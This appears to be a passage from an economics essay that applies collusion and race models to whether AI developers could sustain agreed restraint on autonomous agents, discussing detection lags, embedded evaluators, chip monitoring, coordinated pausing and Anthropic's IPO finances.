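A firm that cuts its price loses its advantage on the day its rivals match it. A technical lead lasts longer, and the rivals may be unable to do anything about it even if they notice at once. Schinkel and Spiegel include this problem in an appendix, where the two firms are locked into their earlier investment choices in each new period with probability ρ. A firm that cheats keeps earning D until the lock opens, and the condition becomes

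δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − ρR − (1 − ρ)A)

With R at 10, D at 20 and A at 4, the threshold discount factor is 0.63 if rivals can always respond in the next period. It rises to 0.77 if the lead lasts two periods on average, and to 0.94 if it lasts ten. If rivals can never catch up, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

Applying the same condition to the price model gives δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − ρ). With monthly periods and a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum number of firms that can sustain restraint falls from a hundred to ten if a lead lasts ten months on average, and to five if it lasts two years.

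The first developer to sell unsupervised agents may keep an advantage even after rivals release an equivalent product, because it sees earlier where the agents fail on customers' real tasks and can use that to improve the next version. It then earns more than the others in the race that follows, so the cheat's own profit during the race should replace A in the condition. In the first table, raising that profit from 4 to 8 moved the threshold from 0.63 to 0.83. If the early start lets the cheat earn 10 or more during the race, the threat of a race no longer deters it.

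Easy copying can make restraint harder to sustain, even though it lets rivals catch up sooner. Steen and Sørgard describe a model by Volker Nocke in which firms agree to invest little in product quality, and only the threat of heavier investment by the others keeps them to it. If every firm can copy its rivals' improvements, no firm invests much even without an agreement. A is then close to R, and the threat of a race deters no one. Restraint on a technology therefore needs rivals who can catch up quickly but who would still invest far more in an open race than under the agreement.

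Cheating on development is also hard to identify. Steen and Sørgard cite Luís Cabral's argument that research programmes run for a long time, firms struggle to write contracts about future research, and each firm's contribution may be hard to observe.

### Races that end

Firms can retaliate against a cheater only if they will still be competing later. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare notes that collusion may break down in a market that a new product is about to replace, because the future of that market hardly matters to the firms. Some people in AI expect something more drastic, in which one developer gets so far ahead that the others never recover.

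Even a modest chance of becoming the only seller can be enough to undo an agreement. In the example with R at 10, D at 20, A at 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 100, and cheating followed by a race is worth 56. Suppose a firm that cheats also has some chance of becoming the only seller from the next period on and taking everyone's restraint profit. With two firms, that profit is 20 a period, and a 31% chance of winning it makes cheating pay. With ten firms, it is 100 a period, and a chance of just over 5% is enough.

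Felstead cites *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a well-known model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, to support the claim that enmity between teams can increase the danger of an AI disaster. Its simplest case also shows the effect of the number of teams. Each of n teams has a random strength between 0 and μ, and no team knows its own strength or anyone else's. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which reduces its speed by s. The fastest team wins, and its system is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

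Suppose all teams choose the same s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains esx/μ. But if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n, its system is less safe by x, so it loses x/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if that figure is above 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take full care, three choose a safety level of 0.67, four choose 0.5 and ten choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore zero with two teams and 80% with ten. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to win, so each has less to lose from its own carelessness.

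All four teams in a four-team race would gain from a binding promise to take full care, since each would then have a one-in-four chance of a safe victory instead of one in eight. But they run the race only once, so none of them can punish a broken promise afterward. In a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, with the same incentives as the prisoner's dilemma. That description fits the four-team race but not the two-team race, where both teams take full care without any agreement.

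In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down regardless of what its rival does if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough. A developer's willingness to hold back therefore depends partly on whether it thinks a decisive victory or a shared disaster is more likely.

In the race model, the largest number of teams that all take full care is μ/e. That number is two with the figures above, but it would be four if each team regarded a rival's safe victory as half as good as its own. It falls again if developers come to believe that their rivals cannot be trusted with the technology, as many of them already say.

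## How quickly cheating is noticed

The threat of a race deters a developer from cheating only if its rivals would find out. Detection is also central to Stigler's account of collusion in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Firms earn the most in total when they act together as a monopolist, however many there are, yet large groups rarely manage it. Stigler argued that this is because an agreement is only as strong as its members' ability to detect secret breaches. Once they detect a price cut, they match it, and the cheat has no reason to continue.

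According to Stigler, when detection is slow or patchy, firms can set a price only a little above the competitive one, so that cheating gains little, or they can limit the agreement to the parts of the market they can police. AI developers might likewise make an agreement that covers public releases but not internal work.

### Telling a cheat from bad luck

A seller rarely sees its rivals' prices. It does see customers leaving, but customers also leave when no rival is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may just be unlucky to lose 20 of 50, but has good reason to suspect the die after losing 400 of 1,000.

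Stigler calculated how much business a firm could win through secret price cuts before its rivals inferred what it was doing. In his model, a firm suspects a rival if it loses unusually many customers and that rival gains unusually many of them. The figures below show the extra sales as a percentage of the firm's average sales. They assume 100 established buyers, of whom 90% would normally return to the same seller, and 25 new buyers in each round.

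| Number of sellers | Undetected gain from each rival | Undetected gain from all rivals | Undetected gain from new buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 49% | 24% |

A cheating firm can take about the same small amount of business from each rival without being noticed, whatever the size of the group, so it can gain more in total when it has more rivals. New buyers make cheating even harder to notice because they have no usual seller that would notice losing them, and a young market such as the one for AI agents has many new buyers.

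Rivals can catch smaller breaches by pooling information. If nine of the ten sellers compare their losses, the tenth can take about 29% from them undetected instead of 49%. Stigler noted that pooling gets more expensive as the group grows, and that one of the firms supplying the information may be the one cheating.

Stigler admitted that his own evidence for the theory was thin. In four American states, radio advertising rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, and the margin of error was wide. He thought this fitted his model, in which the number of buyers and the share of new buyers matter as much as the number of sellers.

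### What a delay does to the number of firms

The conditions so far mostly assume that rivals respond in the next period. Suppose instead that they respond L periods after a firm starts to cheat. In the price model, the cheat earns the whole joint profit π in each of those periods and nothing afterward, which is worth π(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) today. A firm that keeps the agreement earns π/n in every period, worth (π/n)/(1 − δ). Keeping it pays at least as well when

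δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A lag in noticing cheating has the same effect as making the firms less patient. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, show that, in general, restraint holds only if δᴸ is at least (D − R)/(D − A).

The table gives the largest number of price-setting firms that can sustain an agreement at two discount factors. If each period is a month, these factors correspond to annual interest rates of about 13% and 44%.

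| Months until rivals respond | Monthly discount factor 0.99 | Monthly discount factor 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 |
| 3 | 33 | 11 |
| 6 | 17 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 24 | 4 | none |

If rivals discover a more autonomous agent after three months and need another six to build their own, L is nine.

Overgaard and Møllgaard also treat detection as random. If rivals have a probability p of noticing a breach in each period, the condition in the price model becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + p). With a one-in-ten chance each month and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is ten firms, the same as when a technical lead lasts ten months on average. The model assumes that rivals never learn later of a breach they missed at the time, which would be too pessimistic for a secret training run that eventually led to a product.

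### Why innocent firms get punished

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak, and the firms cannot tell which has happened. So they agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time and then return to restraint.

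In the model, the threat of a price war keeps every firm from cheating. Every price war therefore begins with a fall in demand, and every firm knows this. The firms still start price wars because, if they did not respond to a low price, each of them could overproduce and blame the low price on weak demand.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though none of them cheated, a pattern close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. In normal times they also restrict output less than a monopolist would, which lowers their profit but allows price wars to be rarer and shorter.

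The loss from false alarms grows with the number of firms. Suppose each period in the price model is a month, the discount factor is 0.99, cheating always sets off a race, and a false alarm sets one off in 2.5% of normal months. The race must last long enough to deter cheating.

| Number of firms | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of months spent racing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 5% |
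| 4 | 4 months | 9% |
| 10 | 13 months | 25% |
| 20 | 49 months | 55% |

With 29 firms or more, even a race that never ends is too weak a threat. Without false alarms, the limit would be 100.

A race set off by a false alarm could hurt developers far more than losing a few months' profit, because a new technology is harder to undo than a price change. They would have reason to demand strong evidence before retaliating, which lengthens the lag between cheating and the response.

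Under Green and Porter's model, a burst of racing followed by renewed restraint may be part of a stable arrangement, so it is weak evidence that restraint has failed permanently.

### When each firm sees something different

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together. AI developers would more often have private evidence. Suppose one developer hears from a newly hired engineer that a rival is using an unreleased model in its research, while the others hear nothing. If it responds by racing, the others may think it is the one cheating, but if it waits because it doubts they would follow, the real cheat goes unpunished. A developer must therefore judge what its rivals believe as well as what happened, which gets harder with more rivals.

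Communication can help firms that cannot see one another's prices or sales. In the model in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011), such firms will, under some conditions, report their sales truthfully and make payments to one another based on the reports, much as the lysine and vitamin cartels did. Developers would find this hard to copy because, although they could report numbers of training runs or hours of internal use, they have no agreed way to turn those into payments.

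Overgaard and Møllgaard distinguish between information about past conduct, which helps firms police an understanding, and communication about future plans, which helps them reach one. AI executives' public statements about pacing have mostly concerned future plans. To police an understanding, the companies would also need reliable information about what their rivals have already done.

### What rivals can see of autonomy

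Rivals can easily notice a public release, or loosened permissions that apply to everyone. Stigler calculated that if each customer who gets a secret price cut has only a 1% chance of alerting a rival, the chance that some rival hears is 63% with 100 such customers and almost 100% with 1,000. He concluded that collusion holds better against small buyers than against large ones. A developer would struggle to hide that it lets thousands of subscribers run agents without approval, but it might be able to hide the same arrangement with one large bank under a confidential contract.

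Stigler expected secret offers to governments to be easier to detect than those to other large buyers, because governments open sealed bids in public. If a public tender specified how much an agent may do without approval, rivals could see what each developer was offering.

Internal use involves no customers, so no rival loses a sale, but it could still be very valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as able to match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though not at choosing goals. A developer that secretly put such a model to work on its successor might gain months, as might one that secretly trained a model to use tools. Rivals would see only a better product later, which might equally come from more computing power or a good idea. They would face the same uncertainty as Green and Porter's firms, after a much longer delay.

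If rivals respond to a release within a month but learn of internal use after a year, then in the price model with a discount factor of 0.99, up to 100 firms can restrain releases but only eight can restrain internal use. These numbers aren't forecasts, but the gap between them is a good reason to expect restraint on releases to survive in larger groups than restraint on internal use.

Stigler thought research was hard to collude on for another reason, which better monitoring would not solve. Firms can agree on a common policy only if they can tell what the best policy is, and he gave "directions of research" as an example where the alternatives are vague.

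### Evaluators inside the companies

One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thought those redactions were justified.

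Rivals would see only what the evaluators publish, not the internal material. That may be enough, since a rival needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping to a limit, not how its models work. But the exclusions could hide some breaches. If the excluded customer data includes contracts, evaluators might never learn of a private deal that lets one client's agents run without approval.

How soon rivals would learn of a breach depends on when the evaluators report it. The law firm Holland & Knight says Amodei's plan would have evaluators report incidents in real time. Reporting has been slower in practice. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November, according to Tech Trenches, so a breach on the first day would have become public after twelve weeks. In the lag table, shortening the response time from twelve months to three raises the limit on the number of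 firms from 8 to 33 at the higher discount factor, and from 3 to 11 at the lower one.

Infobae describes two lower tiers of auditors, who work less closely with Anthropic. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for every frontier developer to have at least one qualified evaluator publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports.

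Such reviews can be independent in substance. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on model use was too small and too coarse to show much about risk. But this kind of review tests a company's argument and does not search for hidden conduct. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, the public evidence consisted mainly of test results, an alignment audit, the behaviour of released models and the safeguards around them. This evidence helps show how dangerous a model is, but rivals could not use it to check whether researchers had started using a new model before an agreed date.

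Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will see only a slice of its output. Stigler similarly thought that cartel members gained only limited assurance from inspecting one another's accounts. Krell's objection is strongest when the cheating is a single hidden decision. Large-scale cheating leaves many traces, which improves the evaluators' odds. By Stigler's arithmetic, if they have a 1% chance of noticing each forbidden job on the company's computers, they have a 63% chance of noticing at least one of a hundred such jobs.

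Coverage is a bigger gap. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and that six companies signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. But METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access, and only at Anthropic. A developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know about all its important rivals, so thorough inspection of one does little to reassure it about the others.

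### Monitoring chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than code. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would later check these snapshots against the developer's records of how it trained each model. They would also monitor chip sales to prevent hidden stockpiles.

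Inspectors could look for forbidden training runs by checking a random sample of a company's chips. If a run occupies 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. Detection would lag by the time between inspections, perhaps a month or a quarter. Rivals would learn that a large training run had broken the rules, but inspectors could keep the model itself secret.

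The more recent *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and channels for whistleblowers. They designed these for agreements between states, but rival companies face the same verification problem. They warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

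Chip monitoring works better for limits on the size of training runs than for limits on autonomy. An agent that asks for approval may need about as much computing power as one that doesn't, so monitoring would miss loosened permissions. Inspectors would also have trouble telling a company's research use of its own model from ordinary service to customers, unless they could see what the jobs were for.

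### Pausing when a test fails

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme based on models' abilities instead of companies' conduct. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a set of these tests, its developer would pause certain research and development and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would analyse the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

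Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme for AI developers. Pausing could be voluntary and depend on public pressure, or the developers could agree among themselves when to pause. One auditor could test the models of several developers, or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

A shared test gives everyone the same signal, which avoids much of the confusion over private evidence and mismatched triggers. Rivals could learn of a failed test within days. But the tests detect only dangerous capabilities, so a developer that secretly keeps training after a notification breaks the scheme without any test revealing it.

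It also gives developers a reason to test leniently, because a failed test stops their own work. The shared-auditor version handles this best, since developers no longer grade their own tests and the auditor can compare results across companies without revealing one company's secrets to another. Developers would still depend on the auditor to test promptly, and they would also need legal advice before agreeing to pause together or exchange such information.

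### Checking a self-declared delay

The objection that outsiders can't audit Anthropic's training delay also applies to its 14-day wait. According to Tech Trenches, nobody checks the wait, logs which jobs involved the new model, or publishes such a log.

The legal risk of a false statement in a share prospectus gives rivals some assurance that a delay described there is real, though the description can be loose. Anthropic doesn't need to prove restraint that it would exercise whatever its rivals did, but a rival that will hold back only if Anthropic does still needs that proof. Anthropic has also offered to slow down if other developers verifiably do the same, which requires proof from everyone.

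Embedded evaluators are the most direct way to check for cheating. They could probably confirm a training date or read a job log, since neither clearly falls within the categories that Anthropic withholds. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators' summary. In METR's November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

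The 14-day wait is also easier for an evaluator to check than the six-week delay. The wait begins when training ends, an event inside the company that an evaluator can date, although applying the exemption for safety work takes judgement. The six-week delay is measured from the company's plan, and the company can change that plan or misremember it in its own favour. A developer that wanted rivals to believe in its delays could give an evaluator its training schedule in advance.

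## Growing markets, booms and busts

The conditions so far apply to a market of constant size, where a firm weighs one period's gain from cheating against a steady stream of later losses. Those losses are larger if the market is growing and smaller if it is shrinking. Both cases matter here because AI developers' sales have multiplied within a year and investors disagree about how long that growth can last.

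### Steady growth

Suppose the joint profit π in the price model grows at a rate g each period. A firm that keeps the agreement earns π/n now, (π/n)(1 + g) next period and so on, which is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ(1 + g)) today. A firm that cheats still earns π once and nothing afterward. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

δ(1 + g) ≥ 1 − 1/n

Growth therefore has the same effect as extra patience. Four firms need a discount factor δ of at least 0.75 to sustain restraint in a flat market, so restraint fails if δ is 0.70. If the market grows by 10% a period, δ(1 + g) is 0.77 and restraint holds. δ(1 + g) also replaces δ in the general condition, provided that R, A and D all grow at the same rate.

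| Growth per period | δ(1 + g) with δ at 0.70 | Most firms that can hold the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.63 | 2 |
| 0% | 0.70 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 50 |

At growth of about 43%, δ(1 + g) reaches 1 and the formula breaks down. Future profits no longer add up to a finite sum, and taken literally, the formula implies that any number of firms could hold an agreement forever. No market outgrows the interest rate forever, so the formula must be replaced by one in which the growth ends.

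If everyone knows when growth will end, it doesn't help a group that is too large to sustain restraint in the mature market. Four price-setting firms with δ at 0.70 expect to race once the market is flat. In the last growing period they have no later profit to protect, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, as in a game with a known last round.

Restraint is easier to sustain when firms don't know when growth will end. Let q be the chance each period that growth stops and restraint stops with it. The condition becomes δ(1 + g)(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n. With g = 50%, δ = 0.70 and q = 25%, the left side is 0.79, which is enough for four firms but not for five.

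### Growth that attracts another firm

These formulas keep the number of firms fixed, but a growing market attracts new ones. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) studies firms that compete on quantity and expect growth to bring in a newcomer. It finds that the prospect of entry can completely undermine restraint before the newcomer arrives, even when the larger group could sustain it afterward. This happens because cheating lowers prices early, which discourages the newcomer from entering.

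The earlier example of two quantity-setting firms, which each earn 1,800 under restraint, 1,600 in a race and 2,025 by cheating, shows how. Suppose the market has just grown large enough to interest a third firm, which needs 1,000 a period to cover its costs. If the two firms hold back and include it in their agreement, it will earn 1,200, so it enters. If they race, it would earn only 900, so it stays out. A firm that keeps the agreement earns 1,800 now and 1,200 a period thereafter, while one that cheats earns 2,025 now and 1,600 a period thereafter. Cheating is therefore more profitable however patient the firms are, even though a discount factor of 0.57 would be enough for three firms to sustain the agreement after entry.

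Firms have an extra reason to cheat just before a third firm enters, because a race may delay its entry or deter it altogether. This incentive weakens if the market keeps growing, since the third firm will eventually enter even during a race. Correia da Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos still find the incentive in *Sustaining collusion in markets with entry driven by balanced growth*, which allows growth to vary over time.

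It is doubtful that AI developers could use a race this way. A newcomer with a rich owner may be able to go years without covering its costs. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027 in developing its Colossus data centres. A price war would have to be very long to discourage spending on that scale, so the main effect of entry in AI is probably to raise n.

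### Why economists disagree about booms

Demand also rises and falls around its trend, and economists disagree about which part of the cycle is most dangerous for an agreement.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that collusion is harder to sustain in a boom than in a slack period. Take three price-setting firms with a discount factor of 0.70, and let the joint profit be 1 in a slack period and 2 in a boom, with each equally likely in every period regardless of the past. A firm that cheats gains two-thirds of the joint profit, which is 0.67 in a slack period and 1.33 in a boom. In either case it gives up an average of 0.5 in every later period, which is worth 1.17 today. The firms can therefore sustain full restraint in a slack period but not in a boom, although they could always sustain it if demand were steady.

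Firms can keep part of their restraint by asking less of each other in booms. With these figures, they can sustain a joint profit of at most 1.4 in a boom, instead of 2, and can still sustain full restraint in slack periods. If each customer buys 1 − p units at price p and the goods cost nothing to make, the boom price is 0.23 instead of 0.50.

Firms that can choose only between full restraint and none do much worse. They would race in every boom, which cuts the value of future cooperation to 0.39, too little to deter cheating even in slack periods. Developers who agreed not to release a certain kind of agent at all could be in this position. If they agreed instead on which actions need a person's approval, they could loosen those rules in a boom, though customers may object when the developers tighten them again.

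Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, agree that the gain from cheating is largest in a boom, but find that collusion is hardest in a recession. The firms in their model know the cycle in advance, so they know that a race started while demand is falling will cost them little. Suppose joint profit cycles through 1, 2, 4, 2, and δ is again 0.70. The table gives the largest number of firms for which cheating does not pay at each point in the cycle, if all expect full restraint later.

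| Point in the cycle | Joint profit | Most firms for which cheating does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Trough | 1 | 6 |
| Rising | 2 | 4 |
| Peak | 4 | 2 |
| Falling | 2 | 3 |

Sales are the same in the rising and falling periods, but the group can be larger when sales are rising. In this short cycle, the group is weakest at the peak, because the gain from breaking the agreement is largest just before sales fall. When demand changes more gradually, the group is weakest after the peak, once demand is already falling.

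The models disagree because they differ on whether a boom predicts future demand. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model it does not, so the temptation to cheat rises while the punishment stays the same. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, a boom that is still building means demand will be higher later, which makes the punishment harsher. Firms in Green and Porter's model cannot observe demand, so the danger for them is an unexpected fall.

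Limited capacity changes these predictions. If unit costs rise steeply with output, a firm that cheats will not want to serve the whole market. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner 1984), an earlier version of their article, shows that the firms can then raise their price again when demand is very high. But scarce capacity also weakens the punishment for cheating, since firms already at capacity have little reason to undercut one another in a race. According to *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, this can reverse Haltiwanger and Harrington's result, so that cheating costs a firm less when demand is rising.

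AI developers were short of capacity in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blamed its quarterly operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. For a developer short of capacity, the quantity model probably describes the temptation to cheat better.

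### What happened in real booms

Rotemberg and Saloner tested their account on cement, cars and railways. The real price of cement fell by roughly half to one percent with each extra percentage point of growth in American national output, although economists had usually described cement makers as cutting prices in recessions. For cars they relied on a study by Timothy Bresnahan, which found that carmakers priced competitively in 1955, when production jumped by 45%, and collusively in the weaker years on either side.

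Their railway evidence comes from the 1880s cartel on the route from Chicago to New York, which Porter also studied. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885. In those years the Straits of Mackinac, on the rival Great Lakes shipping route, were closed for an average of 63 days between April and December, against 45 days in the other four years. More grain therefore needed to travel by rail. The closures are better evidence of demand than rail traffic, which could have risen because a price war made rail cheap. But seven years is a tiny sample, and in 1883 the straits were closed for 58 days without a price war.

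A broader study, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in concentrated manufacturing industries during booms or recessions. But it found that prices in high-margin industries moved more strongly against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted.

The evidence on long-run growth is also mixed. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* summarises three studies. Dick (1996) found that legal American export cartels were more common in growing industries, whereas Asch and Seneca (1975) concluded that slow-growing firms have more reason to collude. Symeonidis (2003) found collusion easiest to sustain under moderate growth, and harder in stagnant, declining or rapidly growing markets. His result is the hardest to reconcile with the simple formula, in which faster growth always helps, and the most relevant to AI, which has grown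 rapidly.

### If the growth in AI continues

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, and its later amendments give the most detailed public figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the annual revenue, and Nolan gives figures for the latest quarters.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the period before |
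|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 840% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 1,090% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

By 31 October Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September. None of these figures separates agents from chatbots, but Anthropic attributes its growth partly to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which carry out complex tasks for the user.

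The simple formula breaks down at growth rates well below 47% a quarter. In the version with an uncertain end, and with an annual discount factor of 0.70, or about 0.91 a quarter, four firms can hold an agreement even if the boom has a 44% chance of ending each quarter, and ten firms can if the chance is 33%. If growth slows to 10% a quarter, those limits fall to 25% and 10%. Taken at face value, the boom should make developers very reluctant to start a race.

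But the calculation assumes that a restrained market would grow as fast as an open one. If customers are paying for autonomy, restraint slows the growth that is supposed to deter cheating. Suppose R starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year, while A starts at 4 and grows by 50%. Racing becomes more profitable than restraint in the sixth year, and firms that foresee this know in advance which round of cooperation will be the last.

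In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on automating AI development, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company that sees its growth this way would lose much more than one quarter's sales if it alone held back.

Revenue is also a poor stand-in for profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The model's R, A and D for Anthropic therefore depend mostly on expectations about later years, which a single bad forecast could change.

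### Customers won during the boom

A boom could also decide who holds the customers afterward. Firms that adopt agents now build their working habits around one supplier, so a developer that cheats during the boom may keep part of its gain once its rivals catch up. In the price model, suppose the cheat goes on earning a share k of the joint profit during the race, and that this profit grows with the market. Restraint then requires

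1/n ≥ 1 − δ(1 + g)(1 − k)

If δ(1 + g) is 0.95, two firms can sustain the agreement as long as a firm that cheats would keep no more than 47% of the joint profit afterward. The limit falls to 21% for four firms and 5% for ten. In a large group, cheating can therefore be more profitable than restraint even if only a few of the cheat's new customers stay loyal.

The prospectus contains some evidence of customer loyalty. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and over half of those spending at least $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. But customers who are buying more may still be able to leave. Most of them pay by use, and the five largest account for about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic warns investors that customers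 could move to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

Third-quarter results support the same conclusion. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to stronger models from OpenAI and others. If customers switch that easily, a firm that cheated would gain a lot at first but soon lose most of it. That would make the agreement easier to sustain than k suggests, and the detection lag would be the bigger concern.

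### If investment falls while the bills remain

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which is close to 90% of the company's October sales rate. About half of the total is due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

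A cost that a firm must pay whatever it does has no direct effect on the critical discount factor, because it lowers R, A and D by the same amount and the formula uses only the differences between them. With R at 10, D at 20 and A at 4, the factor is 0.63 whether the firm owes nothing or 8 a period.

The bill matters when the firm runs short of cash. If demand falls by 30% and the firm still owes 8, it loses 1 a period under restraint, earns 6 once by cheating, and loses 5.2 a period in a race. A firm with savings should still choose restraint. One that cannot pay its next bill needs the 6 now and will behave as if its discount factor were close to zero. Computing power that a developer has already paid for adds to the temptation to cheat, because the developer can use it to serve rivals' customers at little extra cost.

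Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice its commitments due in the following year. In November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth roughly $79 billion before fees. OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for it. A restraint among several developers depends on the one with the least cash, which may be a company that does not publish its finances.

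Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). These four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre owners to announce a spending cut within six months. Buyers were more confident, though PYMNTS surveyed them between May and July. None of the 180 technology executives it surveyed at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budgets.

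If Haltiwanger and Harrington are right, restraint would be at risk once developers expected their sales to fall, before sales actually dropped. A cut in spending on data centres might at first help sustain restraint, because developers would lack the capacity to take on one another's customers. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its suppliers could deliver computing power late, at a higher price or not at all if their own financing dried up.

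Higher interest rates could make a downturn more damaging to restraint. In *Cyclical Markups*, colluding firms care less about future punishment when rates of return are higher or expectations are pessimistic. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports concern that rising rates could make debt unaffordable for some data-centre developers. In the price model, up to 18 firms can sustain an agreement when the discount factor is 0.90 and the market grows by 5% a period. If the discount factor falls to 0.85 and the market shrinks by 10% a period, the limit is four.

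## Unequal firms and firms that stay outside

The conditions so far assume that the firms are identical and all take part. AI developers differ in size, cash and technical lead, and some would probably refuse to join any restraint.

### Firms of unequal size

*Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) studies price-setting firms with limited capacity. Suppose customers will buy 100 units at any price up to 1, and production costs nothing. The agreement divides sales in proportion to capacity, the split Compte and colleagues found easiest to sustain. In the table, the three firms' capacities always total 150.

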